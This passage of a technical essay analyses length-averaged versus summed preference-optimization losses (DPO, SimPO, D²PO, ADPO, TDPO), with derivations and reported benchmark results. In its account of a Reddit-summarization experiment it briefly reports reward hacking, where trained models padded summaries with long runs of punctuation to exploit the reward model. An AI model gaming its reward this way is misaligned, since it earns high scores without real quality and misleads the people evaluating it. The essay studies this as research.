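Grinsztajn and colleagues stop at the loss and do not state the rate that it maximizes. Malladi comes close by describing r* as the average reward of each token and connecting length normalization to average-reward reinforcement learning, but does not derive an optimal policy. Other closely related results concern an objective that looks like the obvious counterpart of the averaged loss. It keeps the expected reward E[R] and divides the penalty by length inside the expectation:

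E_π[ R(y) − (β/|y|) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ].

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, solved this problem with an entropy bonus in place of the reference policy. They weight each completion's contribution to the entropy, and they recommend 1/|y| as the weight. Changing π(y) slightly changes both the probability of incurring the penalty and the size of its logarithm, so the derivative contains an extra term. With a reference policy, the same calculation gives

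R(y) = (β/|y|) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β/|y| + λ,

where λ is the same for every completion. The term β/|y| does not cancel between completions of different lengths. In Rashidinejad and Tian's loss it appears as an additional margin that depends on 1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻|. The averaged loss of Grinsztajn and colleagues has no such term, so it does not solve this problem.

When all four completions have the same reward, the averaged loss returns the reference policy. At every β, the objective with the averaged penalty is instead maximized by a policy that gives probability 0.122 to each short completion and 0.378 to each long one. Under that policy, the average of ln(π/π_ref)/|y| is −0.056, so the penalty term increases the objective. Unlike a KL divergence, this average can be negative, because the negative log-ratios fall on short completions, where the divisor is small.

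A third version computes the full KL divergence at each state the model visits and averages it over the completion. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) uses this penalty to keep a small model close to a larger teacher during reinforcement learning. The penalty is never negative, so the teacher's policy remains optimal when rewards are equal. The paper gives a closed-form optimum only for the summed penalty. It explains that summing and averaging differ only by a rescaling of β when the length is fixed, but are not equivalent when the model determines the length.

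### The same preferences fit both operators

Any reward on a finite set of completions has one optimal policy under each operator, and that policy reproduces the reward gaps exactly in its own loss. In the table's summed column, the log-ratio is 0.380 for both good completions and −0.620 for both bad ones, a gap of 1 at β = 1. In the averaged column, the log-ratio divided by length and multiplied by β = 5 is 0.310 for both good completions and −0.690 for both bad ones, also a gap of 1. Under either policy, the modeled probability that a judge prefers a good completion to a bad one is therefore 73%, and it is 50% for two completions with equal reward.

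With the same outer function h, the two losses are therefore equal on every pair, including pairs not in the training data. We can learn more about R from more labels, but not whether to sum or average. In real training, one loss may still reach a lower value than the other, because a neural network can approximate some policies more easily than others. That difference would come from the network and the optimizer, and would not show that judges want answers rewarded per token.

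The same ambiguity affects attempts to infer a reward from a trained model. If we interpret the policy in the averaged column with the standard operator at β = 1, the long good completion appears to be worth 0.50 more than the short one, so judges should prefer it 62% of the time. Under the averaging operator, the two are worth the same. We have to choose between the operators using something other than the preference data, such as which policy we would rather have or how the models perform after training.

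### SimPO as averaging with a uniform reference

SimPO averages log-likelihoods and uses no reference model. Without its margin, the loss is

−ln σ( (β/|y⁺|) ln π(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) ln π(y⁻) ).

This is the averaged DPO loss with a reference policy that chooses every token, including the end token, uniformly from a vocabulary of K tokens. A completion y then has reference probability K^(−|y|), so its average log-likelihood under the reference is −ln K whatever its length. This term is the same for both completions in a pair, so it cancels.

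The uniform reference cancels because the loss averages the log-likelihood over tokens. In a summed loss, it would contribute −|y| ln K for each completion, which doesn't cancel when the completions differ in length. *SimPO* (2024) writes the reference model's contribution to ordinary DPO as a margin, β ln π_ref(y⁺) − β ln π_ref(y⁻). For averaged DPO with the uniform reference, the corresponding margin is zero.

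Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, treat SimPO's fixed margin as a substitute for the reference term. However, swapping the preferred and rejected completions reverses the sign of the reference term, which is a property of the completions, while the fixed margin still favors whichever completion is labeled as preferred. The margin is therefore part of the link function.

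Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO differently. They maximize expected reward plus α times the entropy of the policy over whole completions, which gives π(y) = exp(R(y)/α)/Z. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model produces a loss that has no reference policy but sums the log-likelihoods instead of averaging them. They then divide α by the length, which they describe as an empirical modification that does not follow from the derivation. If we put α/|y| into their formula for the reward, the partition term becomes (α/|y|) ln Z and no longer cancels. The operator F solves this by letting the normalizing factor depend on length. Choosing F already assumes averaging, so F is no reason to average, but it lets us identify a policy for which SimPO's loss without the margin is exact.

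Maximizing plain entropy also implies a reference policy, which is uniform over completions instead of tokens. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each additional position multiplies the number of possible completions by nearly 50,000. To offset this, the reward would have to fall by about 10.8α for every extra token. Çağatan and Akgün observe that longer responses trivially increase the entropy, and they normalize the entropy term by length in their reinforcement learning experiments. The reward in those experiments, R(y) − (β/|y|) ln π(y), has the extra β/|y| term that Rashidinejad and Tian found, so it is not quite SimPO's objective. If most completions have similar lengths, the extra term makes an unusual completion of twice that length about 2.7 times as likely.

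The rate that SimPO without a margin does maximize follows from A(π). The divergence from the uniform-token reference is E_π[|y|] ln K − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the policy over completions. Substituting this into A(π) and moving the constant β ln K to the other side gives

c′ = max_π ( E_π[|y| R(y)] + β H(π) ) / E_π[|y|], with c′ = c + β ln K.

SimPO's optimal policy is then π(y) = exp(|y|(R(y) − c′)/β). These probabilities must sum to one. With zero rewards and β = 1, that condition is the equation Claude Shannon used in 1948 to find the capacity of a noiseless channel whose symbols take different amounts of time to send.

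If the four completions in the table were the only possible ones, SimPO at β = 5 would give these probabilities:

| Completion | Average log-likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Short good | −0.289 | 0.561 |
| Long good | −0.289 | 0.056 |
| Short bad | −0.489 | 0.376 |
| Long bad | −0.489 | 0.008 |

This third policy also fits the same preferences exactly. Its implicit reference gives long completions far less probability than the reference policy in the earlier table, and this changes the result more than the reward does. In real text, there are many more long completions than short ones, which counteracts this effect.

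The average log-likelihoods in the table have the right order, but a model that samples its answers produces each one with its total probability, so the short bad completion appears nearly seven times as often as the long good one. This also qualifies one of the arguments for SimPO, Çağatan and Akgün's claim that its reward ranks completions in the same order as their likelihood when the model generates text.

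A policy that chooses tokens uniformly produces gibberish, so a penalty for departing from it doesn't help keep the model's writing fluent. In averaged DPO, a completion that the original model would almost never produce stays improbable unless its reward is high enough to compensate. Under SimPO's optimal policy, a completion's probability depends only on its reward and length. The preference data provide little information about the reward of text unlike the answers that judges compared, so in practice SimPO must rely on the model's starting point and the amount of training, instead of a reference model, to keep the writing fluent.

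## What happened when length averaging was tried

Compared with the summed loss, averaging should favor long good answers and short bad ones if training reaches the optimal policy. In the first controlled experiment, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained Llama2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and IPO, each with and without averaging, and kept the rest of the training unchanged, but they did not look for the predicted pattern.

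They first fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries, then trained a reward model on human preference pairs. The reward model matched the human label on 89% of the training pairs and about 72% of the validation pairs. It then replaced the human judges, re-ranking the two summaries in every training pair and scoring the summaries that the trained models wrote. If the reward model is biased toward long summaries, length therefore counts as quality in both training and evaluation. A fixed reward model also ranks a given pair the same way each time, so the labels are unanimous and the DPO loss has no finite minimizer. How far DPO moves the model then depends on when training stops.

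Training lasted two epochs (passes over the data), or about 1,200 steps. The averaged versions' reward rose more slowly at first, then overtook the standard versions' and settled at a similar level. Their summaries were shorter than the standard versions' early in training and longer at the end. By then all the methods showed reward hacking, with summaries that trailed off into long runs of punctuation. Grinsztajn and colleagues found this more pronounced in the averaged versions, although the most extreme example they print, several lines of "?!", comes from standard DPO.

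To compare length and quality without the reward hacking, they discarded the last half epoch and plotted average reward against average length for the earlier checkpoints. At a given length, the length-averaged versions had higher reward. This is encouraging, but each method's checkpoints come from a single run, and the plot does not show how far each policy had moved from the reference. They had also chosen β by the reward at the end of training, which this comparison excludes.

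### The best β moved by a factor of 30

Because averaging only divides β by L when every completion has the same length L, the best β for the averaged loss should be about L times the best β for the summed one. Grinsztajn and colleagues tried five values for each method. These gave the highest final reward:

| Loss | Summed | Averaged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| IPO | 0.01 | 0.3 | 30 |

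Their main text describes the change as tenfold, but the values in their appendix differ by a factor of 30, which implies summaries of about 30 tokens. The 16 samples they print from the first epoch range from 23 to 45 words and average 34. That average is probably 40 to 50 tokens, counting punctuation and words that the model splits. Neighboring values in their sweep differ by a factor of about three, so the ratio could only be near 10, 30 or 100, and 30 is closest to the sample lengths. A ratio of 10 would imply summaries of about eight words.

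The results therefore support the rescaling prediction about as well as such a coarse sweep can. But that prediction covers only the theory's easy case, where lengths are equal. The sweep doesn't test the factor |y| in the optimal policy, which matters only when lengths differ.

The chosen values of β also help explain the reward hacking. With unanimous labels, standard IPO at β = 0.01 has a target log-ratio gap of 0.5/0.01 = 50 between the two summaries, which is more than 1 per token. A penalty that weak leaves the policy a lot of room to exploit the reward model, with or without averaging.

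### Averaging without a reference policy

Much of the case for averaging rests on an older ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time. *SimPO* trained two versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of answers. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

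| Training loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without its margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

Removing the averaging hurt performance the most, and the resulting models wrote long, repetitive answers. The operator analysis predicts the extra length. Without averaging, SimPO's implicit reference is uniform over completions, nearly all of which are very long, so only the preference data limit length.

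DPO also sums log-probabilities over tokens, but its reference policy already assigns realistic probabilities to short and long answers. The ablation therefore shows that a loss without a reference policy needs some correction for length, but not whether DPO needs one too.

A poorly chosen β could have contributed to the damage. SimPO usually works best with β between 2.0 and 2.5. Without length averaging, the same β would make the scaled log-likelihood gap between two answers of several hundred tokens hundreds of times larger. But CPO, another method in the comparison, sums log-likelihoods without a reference model and adds a supervised term. The researchers tuned CPO separately, and its answers were still about 50% longer than SimPO's, so poor tuning probably doesn't fully explain the excess length.

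The difference was smaller between two older losses, RRHF and the original SLiC-HF. They are similar, but RRHF averages the log-likelihoods. Its length-controlled win rate was higher than SLiC-HF's by 0.7, 1.2 and 4.4 points in three settings and lower by 0.2 points in the fourth. SLiC-HF also has a margin, which RRHF lacks, so even these differences may not come from averaging.

*SimPO* also reports the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-likelihood: 0.82 without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The last figure is close to the value before preference training. This correlation is a poor guide to how much a model writes, since DPO had a higher correlation than SimPO but its answers were about as long, or slightly shorter.

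When the preferred answer was the shorter one, the model trained without averaging gave that answer a lower average log-likelihood than the longer one. The researchers conclude that the model learned poorly from such pairs. But its training loss used the summed log-likelihood, which is usually higher for a shorter answer even before training, so the loss on those pairs was probably already low.

### Cutting bad answers short

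Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that length averaging also has a loophole. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more context, so average log-likelihood tends to rise with length. They confirmed this trend for two base models on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. They reason that if a loss lowers the average log-likelihood of bad answers, the model could satisfy it by ending those answers early. They call this the URSLA shortcut.

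The trend is well supported, but the inference from the trend to the shortcut is weaker. Training cannot shorten a rejected answer, because its text is fixed in the data. The model can instead raise the probability of the end token partway through, which makes the rest of the text less likely. It may then stop early when it writes a similar answer. But a higher end-token probability partway through also lowers a summed log-likelihood, so it does not explain why averaging would be worse.

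A better reason follows from the formula for the averaged optimum. A completion's log-probability changes by |y|(R − c)/β, so a bad answer, with R below the best rate c, is penalized for every token. Cutting it from 400 tokens to 100 reduces the total penalty unless the cut makes c − R more than four times as large. This also holds with a reference policy, although the reference may give little probability to stopping in mid-sentence. The loophole that Gupta and colleagues describe is specific to losses without a reference policy, because when the loss uses log-ratios, every answer starts at zero whatever its length.

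The formula also predicts that good answers get longer, a prediction that does not follow from the URSLA argument. In the four-completion example, with lengths of 2 and 10 tokens, good answers average 7.0 tokens and bad ones 4.0 at the optimum of the length-averaged loss. Under the summed loss, both average 6.0. The average over all answers rises only from 6.0 to 6.2, so a test of the prediction has to measure the lengths of good and bad answers separately.

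Gupta and colleagues compared lengths over all answers and found that SimPO's were shorter than those of their own method, REFA. In other experiments SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's, so averaging does not consistently shorten answers.

REFA penalizes ending an answer before it reaches the length of the longest answer to the same prompt. Raising the penalty made outputs longer, and a moderate penalty improved win rates. In a different setup, however, the length-controlled win rate was highest at a moderate setting of a term that shortens answers. Better scores after a change in length are therefore weak evidence that truncated bad answers were the original problem. REFA's best version beat SimPO by 3.1 points on Mistral-Base, but it was trained on several scored answers per prompt, while SimPO used only pairs.

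### Comparing answers of equal length

A more direct remedy is to make the two answers equally long before computing the loss. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* with a procedure they call POET, which cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Summing and averaging then differ within a pair only in the scale of β.

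Xiao and colleagues prove that truncating answers leaves DPO's optimal policy unchanged if the labels compare the truncated answers by the reward so far plus the value of continuing from there. This condition follows from the telescoping identity, by which β times the log-ratio of an unfinished answer equals that sum minus V(x). Real labels compare whole answers instead. To test how much this difference matters, Xiao and colleagues had a model complete the truncated answers and scored the results with a reward model. The resulting ranking matched the original in 91% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

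They also tested SamPO, an earlier method that keeps a random sample of tokens, equally many from each answer. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-Base:

| Loss | Whole answers | Random tokens (SamPO) | Equal-length truncation (POET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (summed) | 12.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| SimPO (averaged) | 20.0% | 19.6% | 24.2% |

The middle column separates the effect of length from the effect of position. A random sample of an answer's tokens has, on average, the same mean log-likelihood as the whole answer, so SamPO should barely change a loss that already averages, such as SimPO's. As expected, SimPO's score and output length hardly changed. In DPO, sampling m tokens from each answer gives roughly the averaged loss with weight βm. This sampling raised DPO's score by 9.5 points and shortened its outputs by 16%. This is the best evidence here that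 averaging can help a loss that keeps its reference policy, though it comes from one model and one DPO baseline.

Adding truncation to SimPO's averaging raised its score by another 4.2 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to the greater emphasis on early tokens, because early mistakes can spoil everything that follows. Training on less text does not by itself explain the gain. When they cut each answer to 75% of its own length, SimPO's score fell to 11.9%, while cutting both to 75% of the shorter answer's length gave 24.5%.

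The gap in answer length between SimPO and DPO grew after truncation. On Mistral-Base, SimPO's answers were 13% longer than DPO's before truncation and 38% longer after it. If summing and averaging each had a length bias that truncation removed, the gap should have shrunk. The remaining difference must come from something else that separates the methods, such as the reference policy, the margin or β.

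Truncation helped most where answers differ early. In a safety test on harmful requests, it raised the share of safe responses from 45% to 82% for DPO on Mistral-Base, presumably because a refusal is usually apparent from its first words. But it lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points in a setting where it left 93.8% of rankings unchanged. In the Mistral-Base setting, where DPO gained 11.8 points, only 91.4% of rankings were unchanged, so this percentage does not reliably predict when truncation will work. Xiao and colleagues warn against using truncation on tasks decided at the end of the answer, such as mathematics. They add that direct preference methods are rarely used for such tasks. Some developers, however, have recently used them for this purpose.

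### Recent uses

The *Limite 1B* recipe, for example, applied averaged DPO to a small mathematics model for 140 updates of 128 pairs each. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred solutions and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones.

The model's solutions nevertheless became longer on all seven benchmarks after this stage. The increases ranged from 19% to 59%, with the largest on questions drawn from recent research papers, where the average went from 40,908 to 65,128 tokens. With a limit of about 61,000 tokens per solution, accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on four. Some of the losses may have occurred because solutions reached the limit before they were finished. On the 2025 AIME competition, accuracy rose by 3.4 points under that limit and by 7.7 points under one about twice as high.

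The developers did not train a summed version for comparison, so averaging may still have limited the growth. But the result contradicts their view that dividing by length makes training neutral about length. If the larger model tends to produce longer reasoning, the labels favor length, and averaging does not correct that.

The averaged optimum is also a poor guide to this run. At β = 5, a reward gap of 1 requires the two average log-ratios to differ by 0.2 per token, so the total log-ratios of two 20,000-token solutions would have to differ by 4,000. For 45-token Reddit summaries at β = 3, the same gap requires a difference of 15. The 140 updates in this run are very unlikely to have produced a difference close to 4,000, so the longer solutions probably reflect the early direction of training more than the optimum.

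Khorasani and colleagues tested length averaging while keeping the reference policy. Their full method adds averaging to their preference-strength margins and learned noise scale, and they also trained versions without some of these parts. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model trained with each version beat one trained with ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, according to a reward model.

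| Version | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Margins only | 54.8% | 56.6% |
| Margins and learned scale | 55.8% | 65.3% |

In the first row, averaging adds 1.8 points, well within the uncertainty of about 3.4 points on each figure. In the second, it adds 9.5 points, but it also changes the data used to fit the noise scale, so it alters two parts of the method at once. Khorasani and colleagues prove that varying lengths can distort the fitted scale in a summed loss, which may account for much of the gain. The averaged model with the learned scale wrote answers 4% shorter than DPO's, so longer output does not explain its advantage. All these results come from a single random seed.

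The general claim now appears in teaching material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the factor 1/|y| in SimPO "naturally prevents length bias".

### Judges, training time and β

These results can reverse depending on how answers are judged. When Xiao and colleagues added truncation to DPO on Llama-3-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the raw win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%. The win rate also fell, from 36.3% to 29.1%, on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions scored without a length correction. The new answers were 19% shorter. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw scores to the judge's tendency to score long answers higher. They also note that the corrected score tracks human votes more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 against 0.93. That is a good reason to prefer the corrected score in general, but the shorter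 answers to technical questions may also have left out something useful.

In Khorasani and colleagues' experiments, SimPO beat DPO on 58.9% of the 800 prompts when a reward model judged the responses. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same models had length-controlled win rates of 15.3% for SimPO and 16.4% for DPO.

Averaging changes how fast the policy moves, so a comparison after a fixed number of training steps partly measures speed. In the Reddit experiment, standard DPO looked better early and averaged DPO looked better later. Plotting reward against divergence from the reference policy, as the original DPO experiments did, would reduce this problem. *SimPO* reports divergence and win rate at several values of β, but these measurements compare SimPO with DPO, and the two methods differ in more than averaging.

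The same measurements show how much β can matter. On Mistral-Base, a smaller β improved SimPO's win rate even though it increased the divergence, while on Llama-3-Instruct a value as high as 10 worked better. Grinsztajn and colleagues swept β for both versions of each loss. But Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune their baselines, and Xiao and colleagues took their settings from the SimPO experiments.

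Using another group's settings does not guarantee the same ranking of methods. Starting from Llama-3-Base, the SimPO researchers reported Arena-Hard win rates of 23.4% for SimPO and 15.9% for DPO. Xiao and colleagues, using the same starting model and dataset, measured 13.5% for SimPO and 18.6% for DPO. Because two groups can get such different results for the same two losses, a difference of a few points between an averaged loss and a summed one is not enough to show that the operator caused it.

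## Discounting, prefix-by-prefix comparison and other penalties

Length averaging is one of several changes that researchers have made to the DPO loss. Others include a discount on later tokens, a separate comparison at every token, and a penalty other than the KL divergence. The same steps work for all of them: write the Bellman equation, solve it for the token reward, add up the result over a completion, and identify the resulting policy.

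### A discount on later rewards

With a discount factor γ below 1, each further token multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. The return becomes G(x,y) = Σ_t γ^(t−1) r(s_t,a_t), and the Bellman equation is

V(s) = β ln Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( (r(s,a) + γV(s′))/β ), with V = 0 after the last token.

Solving for the log-ratio as before gives

β ln[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

A plain sum of these terms no longer telescopes, because one token contributes γV(s′) and the next contributes −V(s′). If we first multiply the equation for token t by γ^(t−1), the values cancel again:

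Σ_t γ^(t−1) β ln[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = G(x,y) − V(x).

Clavier and colleagues state this equation for completions with known rewards, starting from any point in the text. For a preference pair, V(x) cancels. Writing ℓ_t for the log-ratio of token t, we get

loss = −ln σ( Σ_t γ^(t−1) β ℓ_t⁺ − Σ_t γ^(t−1) β ℓ_t⁻ ).

A loss that gives early tokens more weight is therefore the exact counterpart of DPO for judges who compare discounted returns.

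The labels determine G up to a constant for each prompt, so it helps to write the objective in terms of G. The optimal policy maximizes the expected value of G minus the sum of the token-level divergences, where the divergence at token t has weight βγ^(t−1). The discount therefore weakens the penalty on later tokens. In the two-token tree, suppose the labels still put "ac" ahead of the other three completions by 1, with β = 1:

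| Probability | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a as first token | 0.650 | 0.672 |
| c after a | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| ac | 0.475 | 0.592 |
| ad | 0.175 | 0.080 |
| bc, and likewise bd | 0.175 | 0.164 |

The second token changes more than the first, even though its log-ratio counts for only half as much in the loss. Because of the lower weight, the log-ratio has to be larger to account for the same preference. The completions "ad" and "bc" are also no longer equally likely, although they have the same reward. The formula for π_R doesn't apply here, because a discounted sum of token divergences is not a divergence between two distributions over completions.

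Early in training, by contrast, late tokens change slowly because their small weights give them small gradients. With γ = 0.98, the weight is 0.14 at the 100th token and 0.00004 at the 500th. Real training is unlikely to bring tokens that late close to the optimum, and a partly trained model may have changed mostly in its early tokens.

A developer who has rewards instead of preferences needs to be more careful with discounting. If the reward arrives with the last token and is discounted, a 500-token answer keeps about 1/24,000 of its reward at γ = 0.98. In the tree, with γ = 0.5, the reward of 1 for "ac" would count as 0.5, and the probability of "a" would fall to 0.577.

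### Temporal decay in practice

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, derived the discounted loss from the same Bellman equation and tested it under the name D²PO. They had observed that ordinary DPO changes a model's predictions most at the beginning of an answer and that later tokens are easier to predict. They concluded that improving the early tokens helps more.

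In their main experiments, each model wrote five answers to every prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Their main tables compare D²PO at γ = 0.98 and β = 0.1 with DPO at the same β, but an appendix also reports DPO at β = 0.01. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D²PO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct 8B | 47.6% | 49.9% | 53.5% |
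| Gemma2-Instruct 9B | 53.4% | 57.1% | 59.7% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Instruct 12B | 53.3% | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| Gemma2-Instruct 27B | 53.7% | 59.1% | 60.5% |

The discount adds 5.9 to 8.8 points over DPO at equal β, and 1.5 to 4.8 points over DPO with the smaller β. On Arena-Hard, the set of technical questions, it adds 2.1, 1.2 and 1.2 points over DPO with the smaller β for three of the models, but lowers Mistral-NeMo's score by 1.3 points.

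The smaller β is the fairer comparison because of an implementation detail. By default, Shao and colleagues start the decay at the beginning of the prompt. If the prompt has n tokens, every term in the loss gets an extra factor of γ^n, which is equivalent to replacing β with βγ^n. For a 100-token prompt, 0.1 becomes 0.013. For a 500-token prompt, it becomes 0.000004, and since the gradient shrinks by the same factor, such pairs have almost no effect on training. When they started the decay at the answer instead, the method still beat DPO, but by much less. They concluded that the scale of the weights matters a lot.

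Their test of γ above 1 points in the same direction. At γ = 1.01, the length-controlled win rates were 38.3%, 48.1% and 48.1% for the three smaller models, close to the 40.1%, 47.2% and 47.7% of the untrained starting models. Shao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that emphasizing later tokens is harmful. But a γ above 1 also multiplies the effective β, by 2.7 after 100 tokens and by 145 after 500, and a penalty that strong should keep a model near its starting point.

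The discount also had no consistent effect on answer length. On AlpacaEval 2, answers were 13% shorter than with DPO at β = 0.1 for Llama3 and 11% shorter for Mistral-NeMo, but 12% longer for the smaller Gemma2 model. Four people compared that Gemma2 model's answers on 200 AlpacaEval questions. They preferred D²PO's answer on 116 and DPO's on 48, and called the rest ties.

The Bellman equation makes other weighting schedules easier to classify. If the penalty at state s has weight βw(s), where w is any positive function of the text so far, the inversion gives βw(s) times the log-ratio, and the sum telescopes as before. Power-law decay in the token's position is one such weighting. In the Gemma2 9B experiments, it had a lower length-controlled win rate than exponential decay (57.7% against 59.7%) but a higher score on Arena-Hard (71.2% against 66.4%).

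A linear decay that reaches zero at a fixed fraction of the answer doesn't fit this analysis. Its weights depend on the answer's final length, which is not yet known during generation, so they aren't a function of the state. Length averaging needed a different operator for the same reason. The linear schedule also gives the end of the answer no weight, so the loss does not determine the policy there. The schedule's win rate was 54.5%.

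Discounting makes it easier to drop the reference model. In a summed loss, a uniform reference over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contributes about 10.8 per token, so the reference terms of a 200-token and a 400-token answer differ by 2,164. With γ = 0.98, the token weights add up to less than 50 however long the answer is, and the difference shrinks to about 9. The version of D²PO without a reference model had length-controlled win rates of 53.9%, 60.8% and 62.4% for the three smaller models, compared with SimPO's 50.3%, 58.4% and 55.0%.

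Shao and colleagues also argue from a bound on lost reward that some γ strictly between 0 and 1 must be best. One term of the bound falls as γ rises and the other grows, but the bound can still be lowest at an endpoint. For answers of 500 tokens, it is lowest at γ = 1 if the average total variation between the trained policy and the optimal one is less than 0.001. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' next-token probabilities.

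### One comparison for every token

The discounted loss still makes a single comparison for each pair of answers. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, compare the answers at every position and add up the losses. Their method, ADPO, moves the sum outside the logarithm:

loss = −Σ_t ln σ( β ℓ_t⁺ − β ℓ_t⁻ ).

They derive it from a reward r*(s,a) for each partial answer, where s is the text before the latest token a. They assume that the policy is

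π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r*(s,a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) makes the next-token probabilities add to one.

This formula has r* where the regularized optimum has Q, so it omits the value of the next state. It solves the Bellman equation with γ = 0, in which each token is chosen for its immediate reward alone. If the reward in the tree arrives only with the last token, a and b both have zero reward, and the formula assigns a probability of 0.5 to a instead of 0.650.

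Oi and colleagues nevertheless state that the method preserves the optimal solution of the KL-penalized problem. Their proof sums the prefix rewards over a completion and normalizes over all completions, which does give π_R. But their derivation normalizes the policy at every token. The two procedures agree only if V(s′) is the same for every token that could follow s, because it then cancels in the normalization. This holds when the rewards are optimal advantages, since every state then has a value of zero, but not for the final-token reward, which gives V = 0.620 after a and 0 after b.

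The proof that ADPO can represent any reward has a related gap. Oi and colleagues treat two prefix rewards as equivalent if they differ by a function of the preceding text. Potential-based shaping also subtracts a function of the preceding text, but it adds the same function back at the previous token, so the total reward doesn't change. Without that second step, normalizing the tree's final-token reward reduces the lead of "ac" over "bc" from 1 to 0.38. The conclusion is still correct, because we can always choose the advantages as the prefix reward.

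The judges who provide the labels read whole answers, so minimizing the loss gives a different result from the derivation above. Suppose all six pairs of completions in the tree are equally common, and judges prefer "ac" to each of the others 73% of the time and are otherwise indifferent. Four of the pairs compare a with b at the first position. In two of them a belongs to "ac" and wins 73% of the time, and in the other two it belongs to "ad" and wins 50%. The average is 61.6%, so the loss is lowest when a has a probability of 0.616. At the second position, minimizing the loss numerically gives c a probability of 0.680 after a. The token a gets credit for what follows it, but that credit depends on how the answers in the dataset continue, not on how the best policy would continue.

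### Why ADPO keeps pushing

ADPO and DPO have the same gradient at the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero and every comparison has weight one half. Their gradients differ more as the gap grows. Suppose that in two 200-token answers each position has a scaled gap of 0.05, for a total of 10. DPO's weight on the pair is then σ(−10), or 0.00005, so the pair barely changes the policy. ADPO's weight at each position is still σ(−0.05), or 0.49. ADPO continues to increase the gaps until they are large at single positions, much as DPO would with a far smaller β.

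In most of their experiments, Oi and colleagues split each answer into 256 segments of nearly equal length, sum the log-ratios within each segment, and compare the segments. With one segment, the method is the same as DPO. The first row of the table below shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the second shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for an instruction-tuned model.

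| Test | DPO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 64.37% | 68.08% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 45.8% |

The other three models trained on mathematics gained 1.1 to 2.2 points on GSM8K, and Llama-3-70B gained 1.1. The standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.3 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO scored 44.7%, within about one standard error of ADPO's best version, which used 128 segments. ADPO with 16 segments scored 44.1%, which was already most of the improvement over DPO.

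A weaker effective penalty could explain part of these gains. On GSM8K, Oi and colleagues tried β at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for both methods, whereas Shao and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. Lowering DPO's β from 1.0 to 0.5 helped two of the four models and hurt the other two, so it is unclear from these results how DPO would do with a much smaller β. ADPO also made Gemma-3-12B's solutions to competition problems 2.4 times as long, with a gain of 1.4 points. Oi and colleagues attribute the longer solutions to more explicit intermediate reasoning. For the other three models, average length changed by less than 10%.

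### One step of improvement on the reference

Between ignoring the future and planning for the best possible future lies a third option, which is to assume that the reference policy will write the rest. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, take this approach in a method called TDPO. Let Q_ref(s,a) be the expected reward if the model adds a and the reference policy then finishes the answer. At each prefix they maximize the average of Q_ref minus the KL penalty, which gives

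π(a|s) proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(Q_ref(s,a)/β).

In the tree, Q_ref is 0.5 for a, since the reference policy follows it with c half the time. The three policies compare as follows when the reward arrives with the last token:

| Future that the token score assumes | Probability of a | Probability of "ac" | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ADPO's formula) | 0.500 | 0.366 | 0.310 |
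| Reference policy finishes (TDPO) | 0.622 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Best policy finishes (DPO) | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.357 |

One step of improvement comes close to the optimum here. It can do much worse when the reference policy rarely reaches a high reward, as can CD and VAS, which score tokens in the same way.

Zeng and colleagues turn this target into a loss on whole answers. With no discount, the advantages of any policy, added up along a completion, equal the reward minus that policy's value at the prompt. For their target policy, the reference policy's advantage for a token equals

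β ln[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + β KL(π_ref(·|s), π(·|s)).

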